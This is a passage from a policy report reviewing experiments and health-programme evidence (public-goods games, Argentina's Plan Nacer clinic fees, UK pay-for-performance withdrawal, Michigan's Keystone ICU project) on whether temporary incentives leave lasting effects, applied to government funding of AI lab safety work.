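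Mekvabishvili (2021), in *Can Formal Institutions Lead to the Spillover Effect of Cooperation?*, replaced punishment by other players with penalties from a computer. Over ten rounds of an online game in Georgia, the computer had a 90% chance of inspecting each player and a 90% chance of penalising anyone it caught holding back tokens. The penalty was two tokens for each token held back. Holding back a token gained a player 0.625 tokens but led to an expected penalty of about 1.6 (0.9 × 0.9 × 2), so even a selfish player did best by contributing everything.

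Players contributed an average of 18.5 of their 20 tokens while the computer was checking. Mekvabishvili then removed the penalties without warning. Contributions averaged 8.8 tokens over the next ten rounds, and half the players gave nothing in the last round. A control group that never faced penalties contributed 14.1. The penalised players therefore gave 4.4 tokens more than the control group during the programme and 5.3 fewer afterwards, a persistence ratio of −1.2.

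This is weaker evidence of crowding out than it looks, because the control group played only ten rounds, which Mekvabishvili compared with the other players' second ten. The control group also contributed more on average than any of the 16 groups of participants in an earlier international study. If its members had played ten more rounds, their contributions might have fallen too.

A follow-up, *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas* (Mekvabishvili, 2023), cut the chance of a penalty after inspection from 90% to 10%. This lowered the expected penalty for holding back a token to 0.18, which made free-riding profitable again. Players still contributed 82% of their tokens on average, though contributions declined gradually after the fourth round. When the penalties ended, contributions collapsed to about the same low level as after the strong penalties.

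### When a rule covers only part of what people do

Much of a lab's safety work would lie outside any government programme. An official can check whether a lab ran a required test, but not how hard its staff looked for problems the test didn't cover. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, studied a simple version of this situation. Students in Maastricht and Zurich played two identical public-goods games side by side for 20 rounds, with the same three partners in both, and a rule applied to only one of the games.

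The rule set a minimum contribution, and a player who gave less lost all income from that game for the round. In one version, the experimenters imposed a minimum of 20 tokens, the entire endowment, from the first round. In another, players voted on the minimum each round and the lowest vote applied, so nobody had to give more than they had voted for. A comparison group played both games with no rule.

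Almost nobody broke the rule. In the game it covered, average contributions were 11.1 tokens higher than in the comparison group under the imposed minimum and 8.1 higher under the voted one. In the game without a rule, they were 3.4 and 3.1 tokens higher, so the spillover was 30% and 38% of the direct effect, respectively. The spillover came mainly from existing contributors giving more. Engl and colleagues found no significant increase under either version in the share of players who contributed anything.

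The spillover grew under the voted minimum, from 1.1 tokens in the first five rounds to 4.6 in the last five, but showed no clear trend under the imposed minimum. Voting could explain the growth, since people may feel more attached to a rule they have chosen. The growth could also be due to the voted minimum itself rising, from an average of 7 tokens in the first round to nearly 18 in the last five, as players learned that a higher minimum made them all richer.

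Engl and colleagues tested the two explanations separately with 192 more students. Some groups chose a minimum of either 0 or 20 by majority vote, and most chose 20 from the start, so they had a vote without a gradual rise. Other groups had no vote, and the experimenters imposed the rising minimum that the earlier voters had chosen on average.

| How the minimum came about | Path of the minimum | Average spillover | Trend in the spillover |
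|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters imposed it | 20 throughout | 3.4 | No clear trend |
| Lowest vote in the group | Rose from 7 to nearly 18 | 3.1 | Rising |
| Experimenters imposed the voters' average path | Same gradual rise | 2.0 | Rising |
| Majority vote for 0 or 20 | Close to 20 throughout | 0.7 (not significant) | No clear trend |

The spillover grew wherever the minimum grew, with or without a vote. Voting for a strict rule from the beginning did not produce a significant spillover. A gradual increase therefore explains the growth better than voting does. The largest average spillover, however, came from the strict minimum the experimenters imposed at the outset. Engl and colleagues don't know why a gradual increase matters. One possibility, which they didn't test, is that a low minimum leaves players room to exceed it, so they can see that others are willing to do more than they must.

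After the 20 rounds, the experimenters removed the rule and had everyone play a one-off game with the same partners, then another with strangers. With the same partners, players who had played under either the imposed minimum of 20 or the lowest-vote minimum contributed significantly more than the comparison group. With strangers, the difference was significant only for those who had voted. Players from both versions expected higher contributions from strangers than the comparison group did. They were also more willing to match a given contribution from others, which suggests that their preferences had changed as well as their expectations.

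Even so, the rule seems to have preserved existing cooperation more than it increased it. All the players had played a one-off game at the start, and those who then experienced a rule contributed about as much at the end as they had in that game. The comparison group, after 20 rounds of watching cooperation decline, contributed significantly less. If competition is currently wearing down AI labs' willingness to do safety work, a temporary rule that prevented this could be valuable, but it wouldn't make labs more safety-minded than they had been before.

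### Incentives that weaken peer pressure

Players often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders at their own expense. Fuster and Meier (2009), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, tested whether a payment interferes with this. Their 136 participants, most of them Harvard undergraduates, played six rounds without punishment, then six rounds in new groups in which they could punish each other. In one condition, each unit a player contributed also earned a lottery ticket worth 0.2 units on average, which reduced the personal cost of contributing a unit from 0.6 to 0.4.

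Without punishment, the tickets increased contributions substantially. When players could punish each other, contributions were no higher with tickets than without, because the tickets led players to punish free-riders less harshly and led free-riders to raise their contributions by less for each punishment they received. Fuster and Meier suggest that contributors were less angry because they were receiving something that free-riders weren't. Free-riders may have felt that giving up the tickets already made up for not contributing.

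The tickets remained in place to the end, so this is evidence only of crowding out during a payment. But if engineers who work on safety similarly stop criticising colleagues who skip it, because the government is paying for the work anyway, the lab may have neither the money nor the criticism when the payments stop. Fuster and Meier also note that less punishment saves everyone the cost of punishing, so a group may be better off while the payment lasts.

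The Konstanz experiment offers weak evidence of such an after-effect. Players who could punish cheaply for ten rounds punished less after the price rose than control players who had always paid the higher price. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Bruttel and Friehe think it may help explain why cooperation in those groups declined. They also cite a field experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which a child-care centre began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and lateness remained higher after the fines ended.

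Another experiment supports crowding in. Stagnaro and colleagues (2017), whose design Mekvabishvili adapted, also had a computer penalise players who contributed too little. Afterwards they asked the players to divide some money with someone who had no say. Mekvabishvili reports that people who had experienced the penalties gave away significantly more than people who hadn't. But in an earlier experiment described in the same review, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (2003) used a device that made cooperation profitable for each individual, and found no positive effect on cooperation after removing it.

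### Why the results differ

The most important difference between these experiments may be how their control groups behaved. After fines ended in Lefebvre and Stenger's experiment, players contributed 8.9 tokens on average, which counts as persistence because the control group gave only 3.0. Players in Mekvabishvili's experiment contributed almost the same amount, 8.8 tokens, after penalties ended, but this counts as crowding out because the control group gave 14.1. Engl and colleagues found a lasting benefit, also in comparison with a control group whose cooperation collapsed. Bruttel and Friehe found no benefit after the second round, but cooperation in their control group held steady with the help of punishment.

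These comparisons involve different countries and rules, so the pattern could be a coincidence. If it isn't, a temporary incentive leaves people moderately cooperative, however cooperative they would have been without it. It would therefore help groups whose cooperation would have broken down and hurt groups that would have cooperated anyway. The effect of public funding on AI labs would then depend heavily on how much safety work they would have done without it.

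The length of the follow-up matters too. Engl and colleagues recorded one decision with each set of partners, minutes after the rule ended. In experiments that continued for ten or fifteen rounds, much of the benefit had usually gone by the end. The first round after an incentive ends tests whether people still expect others to cooperate, while later rounds test whether they keep expecting it once they have met free-riders. A norm among AI labs would also have to last after some labs began to free-ride.

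The experiments also differ in what players could learn about one another. When a heavy penalty makes everyone contribute, players can't tell who will continue once it ends. In Engl and colleagues' experiment, the unregulated game ran alongside the regulated one, so players could watch their partners contribute voluntarily while the rule was still in force. This might explain why expectations held up there. It fits less well with Mekvabishvili's follow-up, where cooperation collapsed even though the penalties were weak enough to leave free-riding profitable, which made contributions more informative.

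Whether the later task is new may also matter. Stagnaro and colleagues found greater generosity in a new task that had never had a penalty, whereas Mekvabishvili removed the penalty from a game the players already knew. People who see a penalty disappear may conclude that the behaviour it enforced no longer matters. If a government stops paying a lab for a particular test, the lab might likewise conclude that the test no longer matters, but remain careful elsewhere.

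Cooperation is hard to sustain in a public-goods game because each player always earns more by free-riding. Some researchers have instead used a game in which everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group, so no player gains by slacking once all are working hard. Brandts and Cooper (2006) found that effort in this game stayed above its original level after they withdrew a bonus, but they had no control group that went without the bonus throughout. According to Bruttel and Friehe, Hamman and colleagues (2007) added one and found smaller lasting benefits. A temporary bonus therefore doesn't reliably produce lasting cooperation, even where cooperation can in principle sustain itself.

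### From students to companies

The players in these experiments were mostly students who earned around 20 or 25 euros for about an hour. Lefebvre and Stenger say that researchers need to study periods of days, weeks or months. A norm might take longer than fifteen rounds to form, and the experiments would then understate the benefit of a programme that runs for years. But effects that fade within ten rounds could disappear long before a lab sets its next budget.

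Most of the games also had a known final round, and contributions tend to drop as players approach it. AI labs have no agreed date after which safety stops mattering to their rivals. This should make cooperation easier to sustain, although there was no sign of this in the small test with an uncertain ending.

The players had better information than labs usually have. After every round they saw the amount each of the others had contributed, but not who had given which amount. A lab can't normally see its rivals' safety budgets or how thoroughly they test. Conditional cooperators who have to guess may assume that others aren't cooperating, or may go on believing in a norm that others have quietly dropped.

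The games also leave out competition. A free-rider earns more than the contributors but doesn't take their customers or drive them out of business, as a careless rival in the AI industry can. A lab therefore probably loses more by being the last contributor than a player does. On the other hand, the standard game has no equivalent of safety work that pays for itself.

Companies can also build on a temporary programme in ways that the players couldn't. Nakagawa and colleagues, whose main interest is payments to farmers for conservation, point out that real participants, unlike their players, can discuss what they are doing and invest in machinery or expertise. A company that hired a safety team during a programme would have to decide to dismantle it afterwards, whereas a player starts each round with 20 new tokens and no commitments.

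For these reasons the experiments are better evidence about the people inside a lab than about the lab as a company. Engineers and researchers decide every day how carefully to do work that nobody will check, and most probably take some account of what their colleagues do. They also move between employers. Someone who leaves a lab where everybody ran the tests properly may expect the same of new colleagues, much as Engl and colleagues' players expected more of strangers. But those players met the strangers only once, minutes after the rule had ended, and never found out during the experiment whether the strangers had behaved as expected.

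## Payments to clinics that ended, in Argentina and the United Kingdom

Clinics are a closer match for AI labs than players in a public-goods game, because their staff and routines carry over from one month to the next. Governments have paid clinics for particular kinds of care, then stopped paying but kept collecting the medical records, so researchers can see how care changed afterward. In the Argentine province of Misiones, clinics kept most of an improvement for more than a year after a temporary payment ended. In the United Kingdom, family doctors' recorded care fell within a year of the payments ending.

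### A temporary fee in Misiones

A prenatal check in the first three months of pregnancy lets doctors treat problems such as infections and anaemia before they harm the baby. Argentina's Plan Nacer provided public insurance for mothers and young children with no other cover. Before the trial, only about a third of the women it covered in Misiones had a check in the first three months. Clinics made no special effort to find pregnant women and began care whenever a woman arrived, on average more than 17 weeks into her pregnancy.

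Celhay, Gertler and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Run Effects of Temporary Incentives on Medical Care Productivity*, tested whether a temporary payment would lead clinics to start prenatal care earlier. Argentina's Plan Nacer normally paid clinics 40 pesos, about $10, for each prenatal visit. From May to December 2010, it paid some of them 120 pesos for a first visit before week 13 of pregnancy. The clinics knew from the start that the extra money would stop after eight months.

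An earlier working paper, *Nudging Medical Providers to Adopt and Sustain Better Quality Care Practices* (2017), describes the design more fully. The trial included 37 of the province's 262 primary care clinics. A random draw assigned 18 to the higher fee and 19 to a comparison group. Of the 18, 14 received the fee, because three refused to sign the new contract and another closed. One comparison clinic received it by mistake. Clinics that turn down extra money may differ from those that accept it, so the economists used the original random assignment to estimate the effect on a clinic that received the fee.

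Celhay and colleagues give these estimates in the online appendix to the published article.

| Period | Length | Women at comparison clinics who started care before week 13 | Increase due to the fee | First visit came earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the fee was higher | 8 months | 31% | 11 points | 1.5 weeks |
| Afterwards, same records | 15 months | 34% | 8 points | 1.6 weeks |
| Afterwards, new coding | 9 months | 27% | 8 points | 2.5 weeks |

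While the fee was higher, 42% of women at the paid clinics started care early, compared with 31% at the comparison clinics. Over the next 15 months, the rate at the paid clinics stayed at about 42% while the comparison clinics' rate rose to 34%, so the gap narrowed from 11 points to 8, a persistence ratio of 0.73. That change is small enough to be due to chance, and the effect on the timing of the first visit didn't shrink.

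In the published article, Celhay and colleagues report that the increase lasted at least 24 months, the limit of their data. The evidence for the last nine of those months is weaker because the province changed how clinics coded visits in April 2012. If a doctor ordered an ultrasound to confirm a pregnancy, the clinic now recorded the next visit as the first prenatal one, so women appeared to start care later than they had. Celhay and colleagues argue that this affected both groups alike and so did not change the gap between them. That is true only if both groups ordered these ultrasounds about equally often, and they may not have, because the paid clinics had changed how they identified pregnancies.

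The number of clinics with data also fell from 34 to 27. When the economists compared clinic averages instead of individual women, the effect on the share starting care early was no longer significant in one of their two statistical tests. So the trial gives good evidence that the effect lasted 15 months and some evidence that it lasted 24.

A clinic could have earned the higher fee by falsifying dates. Celhay and colleagues compared the clinics' records with estimates of pregnancy length that hospital staff made at birth, and found no sign of cheating. Clinics also had nothing to gain from false dates once the fee had returned to normal, so cheating would not explain why the effect lasted.

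### Why the new routines lasted

In interviews, staff at the paid clinics said they met at the start of the programme to work out how to reach women earlier. Some clinics began to track women who were late to collect their contraceptive pills, and sent health workers to visit them with instant pregnancy tests. Others approached mothers at centres that distributed free milk, or visited teenagers when their parents were likely to be out. Clinics also fixed the days when a gynaecologist would be available, so health workers could book appointments on the spot. Outreach to pregnant women doubled relative to the comparison clinics, and remained at about twice their level during the 15 months after the higher fee ended.

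Celhay and colleagues think the main obstacle had been the difficulty of changing routines. Clinics didn't go back to waiting for patients once the bonus stopped, which suggests they thought early care was worth the effort at the normal fee. The bonus seems to have compensated them for the initial burden of switching, which consisted of staff time, the risk that a new method would fail, and the discomfort of giving up old habits. The economists couldn't tell how much each of these contributed.

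Other evidence supports their explanation. Outreach was profitable before the trial began. Health workers earned about $2 an hour and made about two outreach contacts an hour, so each contact cost the clinic about $1, and Plan Nacer paid $2.50 for it. Clinics could also spend half of their income from prenatal visits on staff bonuses. They were passing up this income, which suggests that something other than low returns had stopped them. The appendix also shows that the fee had a greater effect at larger clinics. A fixed cost would produce this pattern, since a larger clinic earns the fee on more patients, but the comparison includes only 16 clinics.

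Another possible explanation is that the higher fee created a norm by persuading staff that early care mattered. After the trial, Celhay and colleagues asked each clinic's chief medical officer to rate the importance of starting care before week 13. The average score was 4.8 out of 5 at the paid clinics and 4.7 at the others, and the two groups ranked it almost equally among seven prenatal procedures. Scores this close to the maximum could hide a difference, and ordinary staff may have come to expect more of one another without the medical officer's opinion changing. Still, the trial provides no evidence of a new norm, and the clinics' finances can explain the result without one.

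Those finances depended on public money that never stopped. The government withdrew only the bonus and went on paying 40 pesos for every prenatal visit and more than twice the cost of every outreach contact. These permanent payments made it worthwhile for clinics to continue what the temporary bonus had led them to start. After the trial, which seemed to show the value of a temporary incentive, Plan Nacer made a lasting change to its fees by adding a separate rate for first visits in the first trimester, according to *Nudging Medical Providers to Adopt and Sustain Better Quality Care Practices*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes.

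The earlier visits don't seem to have made babies healthier. Celhay and colleagues found no effect on birth weight, and an apparent fall in premature births after the bonus ended was only marginally significant. They suspect that health workers mostly reached low-risk women, who were easier to persuade but had less to gain. An AI lab's safety routine could likewise last for years yet catch only problems the lab would have found anyway. The clinics didn't neglect other care, as tetanus vaccination and the number of prenatal visits per woman stayed about the same.

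### Payment by indicator in the United Kingdom

Most family doctors in the UK work in small practices that they own and that provide care under contract to the National Health Service. In April 2004 the government began paying these practices for meeting quality targets, under a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The scheme started with more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25% of practices' income, though this share later fell (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*). An indicator might be the percentage of patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading was no higher than 150/90, or the percentage of patients with a serious mental illness who had a written care plan. The figures came from the practices' own electronic records.

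The scheme dropped many indicators at the end of March 2014. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) studied 12 of these and six that practices were still paid for. It used records from 2010 to 2017 for 2,819 English practices, which had more than 20 million patients between them. For each indicator, it compared performance after the change with the level predicted from the earlier trend.

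In the first year, recorded performance fell on all 12 indicators for which payment had ended. Performance barely changed on the six for which payment continued, so a general decline in English practices can't explain the result. The largest fall, of 62.3 percentage points, was in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and the share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 10.7 points.

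Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* that officials tended to drop indicators on which performance was already high and stable, or which measured care that seemed less important, so the 12 indicators were not a random selection. The list in Nursing in Practice includes recording that a patient with epilepsy was free of seizures, and recording advice about long-acting contraceptives. Doctors may have taken the end of payment as official permission to stop.

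### Scotland ends the whole scheme

Scotland provides a better test because it abolished payment for every indicator in April 2016, whatever its importance. The Scottish government wanted to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time for patients. It continued to collect data on some indicators for three years, while England kept its payment scheme. Morales and colleagues could therefore compare 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones on 16 indicators, from three years before the change to three years after.

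One year after abolition, Scottish practices had fallen significantly behind on 12 of the 16 indicators, relative to England and to their own earlier trend. After three years, they were still significantly behind on 10. The table gives the difference in percentage points for some of the indicators, from the largest fall to the smallest.

| Indicator | How the information reaches the record | After one year | After three years |
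|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −31.0 | −40.2 |
| Foot check for diabetes | Staff tick a box | −13.8 | −22.8 |
| Controlled blood pressure, arterial disease | Staff enter a reading | −12.5 | −18.5 |
| Controlled blood pressure, diabetes (looser target) | Staff enter a reading | −6.2 | −10.4 |
| Controlled blood sugar, diabetes (loosest target) | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −3.2 | −5.0 |
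| Controlled blood sugar, diabetes (strictest target) | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −1.9 (not significant) | −2.1 (not significant) |
| Anti-clotting drugs for heart disease | Mostly electronic prescriptions | −0.8 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) |

Many of the declines grew larger over time, whereas the effect in Misiones remained steady. The share of Scottish patients with a serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan fell from 65% in 2013–14 to 24% five years later. By contrast, flu vaccination rates were only 2 to 4 percentage points lower than expected after three years in the four groups of patients studied, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

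Ho and colleagues' later systematic review of the scheme covered 31 indicators that had lost payment. Recorded performance was 10.7 percentage points below the predicted level after one year and 12.8 points below it after three. BMJ Group, whose journal published the review, called these average decreases of 10.7% and 12.8%, but they are medians measured in percentage points. A fall from 80% of patients to 69.3%, for example, is 10.7 points but about 13%. The studies by Minchin's and Morales's teams cover 28 indicators between them and probably supply most of the 31, so the review doesn't independently confirm their findings.

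The review also compares what practices gained when payment began with what they lost when it ended. Among similar indicators with data on both, the typical gain was 3.8 points after one year of payment, and the typical loss was 3.9 points after one year without it. Little of the first year's improvement seems to have lasted. Three years after each change, the gain was only 1.4 points and the loss was still 3.9.

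At face value, the three-year figures suggest that the scheme left practices worse off than if it had never existed, which is what crowding out would produce, but Ho and colleagues advise caution. Care was already improving before 2004, and their estimate of the gain assumes that it would have kept improving at the same rate without the scheme. Some indicators were already close to 100% and had little room to improve. If the earlier trend would have levelled off anyway, the gain from the scheme was larger than 1.4 points, and the loss may only have cancelled it out.

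A separate English payment for alcohol screening may also have caused crowding out. O'Donnell and colleagues (2020), cited by Morales and colleagues, found that screening did not increase when the payment began in 2008 but fell below its 2008 level when the payment ended in 2015.

### Recorded care and real care

A doctor who is no longer paid to record lifestyle advice may still give the advice without recording it. If so, the figures exaggerate how much care patients lost, which affects the persistence ratio.

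| Out of 100 patients | Before payment | During payment | After payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive advice | 60 | 70 | 68 |
| Have advice on record | 20 | 70 | 25 |

Suppose nothing else changed over this period, so the level before payment can stand in for a comparison group. In the records, the payment added 50 patients and only 5 of them remain, a ratio of 0.1. In reality, it added 10 patients and 8 remain, a ratio of 0.8. The scheme had a much smaller effect than the records suggested while it was running, but most of that effect lasted.

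Laboratory tests are a way to check whether care changed, because the result of a blood test enters the patient's record automatically, whether or not anyone is paid for it. The 12.1-point fall in thyroid testing must therefore mean that doctors ordered fewer tests. Minchin and colleagues conclude that ending the payments changed care as well as paperwork.

The fall in cholesterol control is harder to interpret. The scheme counted patients with no recent result as having missed the target, so the figure can drop when doctors order fewer tests, even if nobody's cholesterol has risen.

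Scotland's results also suggest that much of the decline was in recording. The falls were largest for boxes that staff tick and smallest for laboratory results and prescriptions. The fall for blood pressure was in between, because a doctor can type a reading into the patient's notes, where colleagues will see it but the scheme's software won't count it. Morales and colleagues give most weight to the treatments and blood-sugar results, and judge that abolishing the scheme probably had small negative effects on care.

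The pattern could also have arisen because busy practices cut the most time-consuming work first. Care plans and foot checks take longer than most of the other tasks, and recording them also depended most on someone ticking a box, so the records can't show how much of this work really stopped. The measures that are hardest to distort fell by anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points, compared with 40 to 60 points for the ticked-box measures that fell most.

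Records can also make a practice's care look better than it is while payments continue. A practice was paid for a care plan if it confirmed that one existed, without evidence that the plan was complete or good. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that the blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year. Some of the apparent decline after payment ended may therefore have been a return to accurate recording.

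It is even less clear whether patients suffered. In an editorial summarised by BMJ Group, Kath Checkland, a professor of health policy at the University of Manchester, saw no need to panic about Scotland, because there was little evidence that such payments had been effective in the long run.

### Why the clinics continued and the practices cut back

The difference is most likely due to running costs. A clinic in Misiones had to learn only once that it could use pharmacy records to find pregnant women. It still had to pay for the visits, but it knew they would bring in more than they cost. British practices had to repeat most of the work each year. A practice that had written 50 care plans one year had to review or rewrite them the next, and the earlier work saved little effort. When the payment stopped, the practice lost its financial reason to continue.

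Plan Nacer ended a bonus but kept paying the basic fee, whereas the British scheme removed the whole payment for an indicator. British practices kept their other income, but none of it depended on writing care plans. This difference in what was withdrawn may matter more than anything about the clinics or their staff. If Plan Nacer had stopped paying for outreach altogether, clinics in Misiones might have cut back too.

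An earlier British withdrawal supports this interpretation. Between 2004 and 2006 the scheme paid for eight indicators that it then dropped, and performance on them held up until 2012. But seven of the eight were for steps such as measuring blood pressure. Practices kept doing this work because they were still paid for controlling blood pressure, which they couldn't demonstrate without measuring it.

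The results are the opposite of what one would expect if people form a norm by doing something for long enough. Scotland's scheme ran for 12 years and the bonus in Misiones for eight months, yet the Scottish payments evidently didn't lead staff to record care plans without being paid to. The payments may even have taught them to see the plans as paid extra work. Morales and colleagues raise the possibility that external payments displaced doctors' professional motivation, and report that health workers in several countries felt less motivated after similar payments ended. Neither British study measured motivation directly, so this remains a guess.

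The governments' reasons for stopping may also have mattered. Clinics in Misiones knew in advance that the bonus was temporary, and its end didn't indicate whether early care was important. The Scottish government abolished its scheme because it thought doctors had better uses for the time they spent on paperwork. Doctors who then recorded fewer care plans were doing roughly what the government had hoped, and some may have spent the time on care that no indicator measured.

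The quality of the evidence differs too. The Argentine trial was randomised but small, with only 769 pregnancies in the months when the bonus was available. The British studies covered millions of patients but had no random assignment, so something else could have changed at the same time. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because randomised trials elsewhere have produced results like Britain's. Ho and colleagues cite two, on treating high blood pressure in the United States and on chlamydia screening in Australia, in which the improvement disappeared after the payments ended.

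Helping clinics change their routines may have a longer-lasting effect than paying them for results. Morales and colleagues describe a trial by Anderson and colleagues (2017) in five countries, which tested 12 weeks of payments for alcohol screening alongside training and support for staff. Nine months later, the training and support still had an effect, but the payments didn't. In three other studies where quality held up after payments ended, the payments had been part of a larger programme of improvements. Training gives staff a skill they can keep using, much as the bonus in Misiones gave clinics a method.

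### Similar work at an AI lab

The safety work most like the outreach in Misiones is hard to design but easy to repeat. A lab might use a grant to build software that automatically tests every new version of a model for toxic output or leaks of private data, and then make the test a fixed step in its release process. Engineers would have to make a deliberate decision to remove that step. If business customers pay more for a reliable model, their money serves the same purpose as Plan Nacer's ordinary fee, giving the lab a reason to keep testing.

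Tests for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, fit the comparison less well. Few customers would pay more for them, so a lab might have no equivalent of the basic fee once a grant ended. The lab would also have to keep rebuilding the tests as models improve.

Other safety work is more like a British care plan, because it has to be repeated. For each new model, a lab may ask outside experts to spend weeks trying to make it misbehave, or have staff write a detailed assessment of its risks. Last year's assessment makes this year's only slightly easier. Investigating suspicious conversations after release takes staff time every day. If public money is the main reason a lab does this work, the British evidence suggests that the work could start to decline within a year after the money ends and keep declining after that.

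Outsiders would probably notice changes in a lab's documents first. A lab that publishes shorter safety reports after a programme ends may be testing as carefully as ever, just as a doctor may give advice without recording it. Another lab could keep publishing long reports while its staff spend less and less time looking for problems. The closest equivalents of a clinic's laboratory results are records that an AI lab's systems create automatically, such as how many tests it ran on each model, how much computing time they used, and how many days passed between the first test and the release. These records are harder to change simply by writing more or less, though they don't show whether the tests were any good.

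Morales and colleagues recommend that health services keep collecting data for some time after they end a payment, preferably in a form that depends as little as possible on what staff choose to record. A government that funds safety work at a lab could require, as a condition of the grant, that the lab share the same automatic records for three years after the last payment. Researchers would also need records from labs that never received a grant. The British studies of withdrawal had no equivalent comparison group, so they can show how far care fell but not precisely how much of the scheme's original benefit survived.

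## A government-funded infection programme in Michigan hospitals

The governments in Misiones and Britain paid clinics for each piece of care. In Michigan, a US health agency paid for a two-year programme meant to change both what hospital staff did and how they thought about safety. This is closer to what Arbel hopes for at AI labs. Infections fell sharply during the programme and were still low years later. But the federal grant was only one of several sources of money and pressure, and some of the others continued after it ended.

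The Keystone ICU project dealt with infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs or fluids. Bacteria can enter the patient's blood through these tubes. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) cites estimates of 82,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units, with up to 28,000 deaths and a cost of about $45,000 per infection.

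### Who paid

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, funded the project from October 2003 to September 2005. AHRQ (2003) announced an award of $454,590 to Johns Hopkins University, which ran the project with the Michigan Health & Hospital Association. That sum may have covered only one of the two years. The health department's press release *Secretary Sebelius Releases Inaugural Health Care "Success Story" Report* (2009) put the savings at $200 million, or about $200 for every dollar invested, which implies a total investment of roughly $1 million.

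AHRQ's *Safe Practices Implementation Challenge Grants* (2003) required recipients to pay at least half of a project's cost, because the agency thought projects were more likely to succeed if recipients contributed. In Michigan, other funders promised far more than half. According to AHRQ's *Patient Safety Challenge Grants*, the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Michigan planned to give participating hospitals up to $10 million in incentives, perhaps ten times the federal grant. In the first year, the insurer paid hospitals for submitting at least 90% of the required infection data. After that, payment depended on how the statewide infection rate compared with a national average.

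The hospitals therefore received the federal grant mainly as a service. They supplied the staff, and outside experts trained them and analysed the hospitals' data.

### What the hospitals did

The programme promoted five practices that the national Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended. Staff were to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin where possible, and remove any line the patient no longer needed. A checklist summarised the five, and a dedicated cart held the supplies.

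To join, a hospital had to send a letter of commitment signed by a senior executive. Each intensive care unit then formed a team that included an executive, the unit's director, its nurse manager, and a doctor and a nurse who could each spend a fifth of their time on the project. The executives reviewed infection data and secured the resources the teams needed.

Before tackling infections, each unit worked on its safety culture, which included learning from mistakes and improving communication. This mattered because nurses had to be willing to object when they saw a doctor skip a step. According to the trade publication Infection Control Today, the plan required immediate "stop now" orders and relied on a workplace that encouraged nurses to speak up when someone broke the safety rules.

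Every month, units reported how many infections they had and how many days patients had spent with a central line. The organisers asked that infection-control staff independent of the unit provide these figures. Teams could compare their rates with other units', and they met at statewide workshops every six months.

### Infection rates after the grant

Pronovost and colleagues tracked each unit for 36 months after it introduced the five practices. The rates below are infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. The last column adjusts for hospital size and type.

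| Months after introduction | Units reporting | Mean rate | Median rate | Adjusted change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 7.7 | 2.7 | – |
| 0–3 | 95 | 2.3 | 0 | −32% |
| 16–18 | 95 | 1.3 | 0 | −62% |
| 25–27 | 88 | 1.6 | 0 | −56% |
| 34–36 | 85 | 1.1 | 0 | −66% |

The drop in the mean infection rate from 7.7 to 1.1 exaggerates the improvement, because a few units with very high rates pulled up the baseline average. In the adjusted figures, which are a better guide, the rate fell by about 12% a quarter for the first 18 months. Over the next 18 months it fell by 1% a quarter, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

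The federal grant ended roughly 18 months after units introduced the practices. Units started at different times, so some reached month 18 after the money had stopped.

Missing data could have distorted these results. Of the 103 units in the original evaluation, 48 supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they had already begun using the practices. Another 13 left after the grant ended because they didn't want to pay a fee the hospital association had started charging for new safety projects. Their infection rates had been similar to those of the other units, but their later rates are unknown. Even if all 13 had returned to their old rates, the average reduction across the 103 units would have been about 58%, counting each unit equally. Pronovost and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the 43 units that reported throughout and got almost the same result.

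The improvement lasted well beyond three years. PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2017) summarises the team's ten-year analysis, in which infections continued to decline through 2013. The mean rate fell from 2.5 in 2004 to 0.76 in 2013, in data from 121 units at 73 hospitals. The 2004 figure isn't a true baseline, because many units had introduced the practices by then, and the group of units had changed, so it can't be combined with the earlier table to measure how much of the original effect survived.

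### How much the programme caused

The original study had no control group, and infections were falling across the country. *Preventing bloodstream infections* reports that the number of patients with central-line infections in US intensive care units fell by 63% between 2001 and 2009. That is about 12% a year if the decline was steady, whereas infections in Michigan's units fell by 12% a quarter while the programme was new.

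The national trend allows a rough estimate of the persistence ratio. If infections in a comparison group had fallen by 12% a year from when the Michigan units started, they would have been about 17% below baseline after 18 months and 31% below it after 36. Michigan's reductions were 62% and 66%. The gap between Michigan and the comparison group would have narrowed from 45 percentage points to 35, giving a persistence ratio of 0.78. The estimate is rough because the national figure counts infected patients without adjusting for how many had central lines, and because it includes Michigan itself.

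Later research gives better evidence that the programme worked. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that compared deaths at 95 Keystone hospitals with those at 364 others in the surrounding region. In months 13 to 22, the odds of dying were 24% below their earlier level in Michigan and 16% below it elsewhere, according to The Hospitalist. Michigan's advantage was in deaths in hospital, but deaths within 30 days didn't fall significantly faster there.

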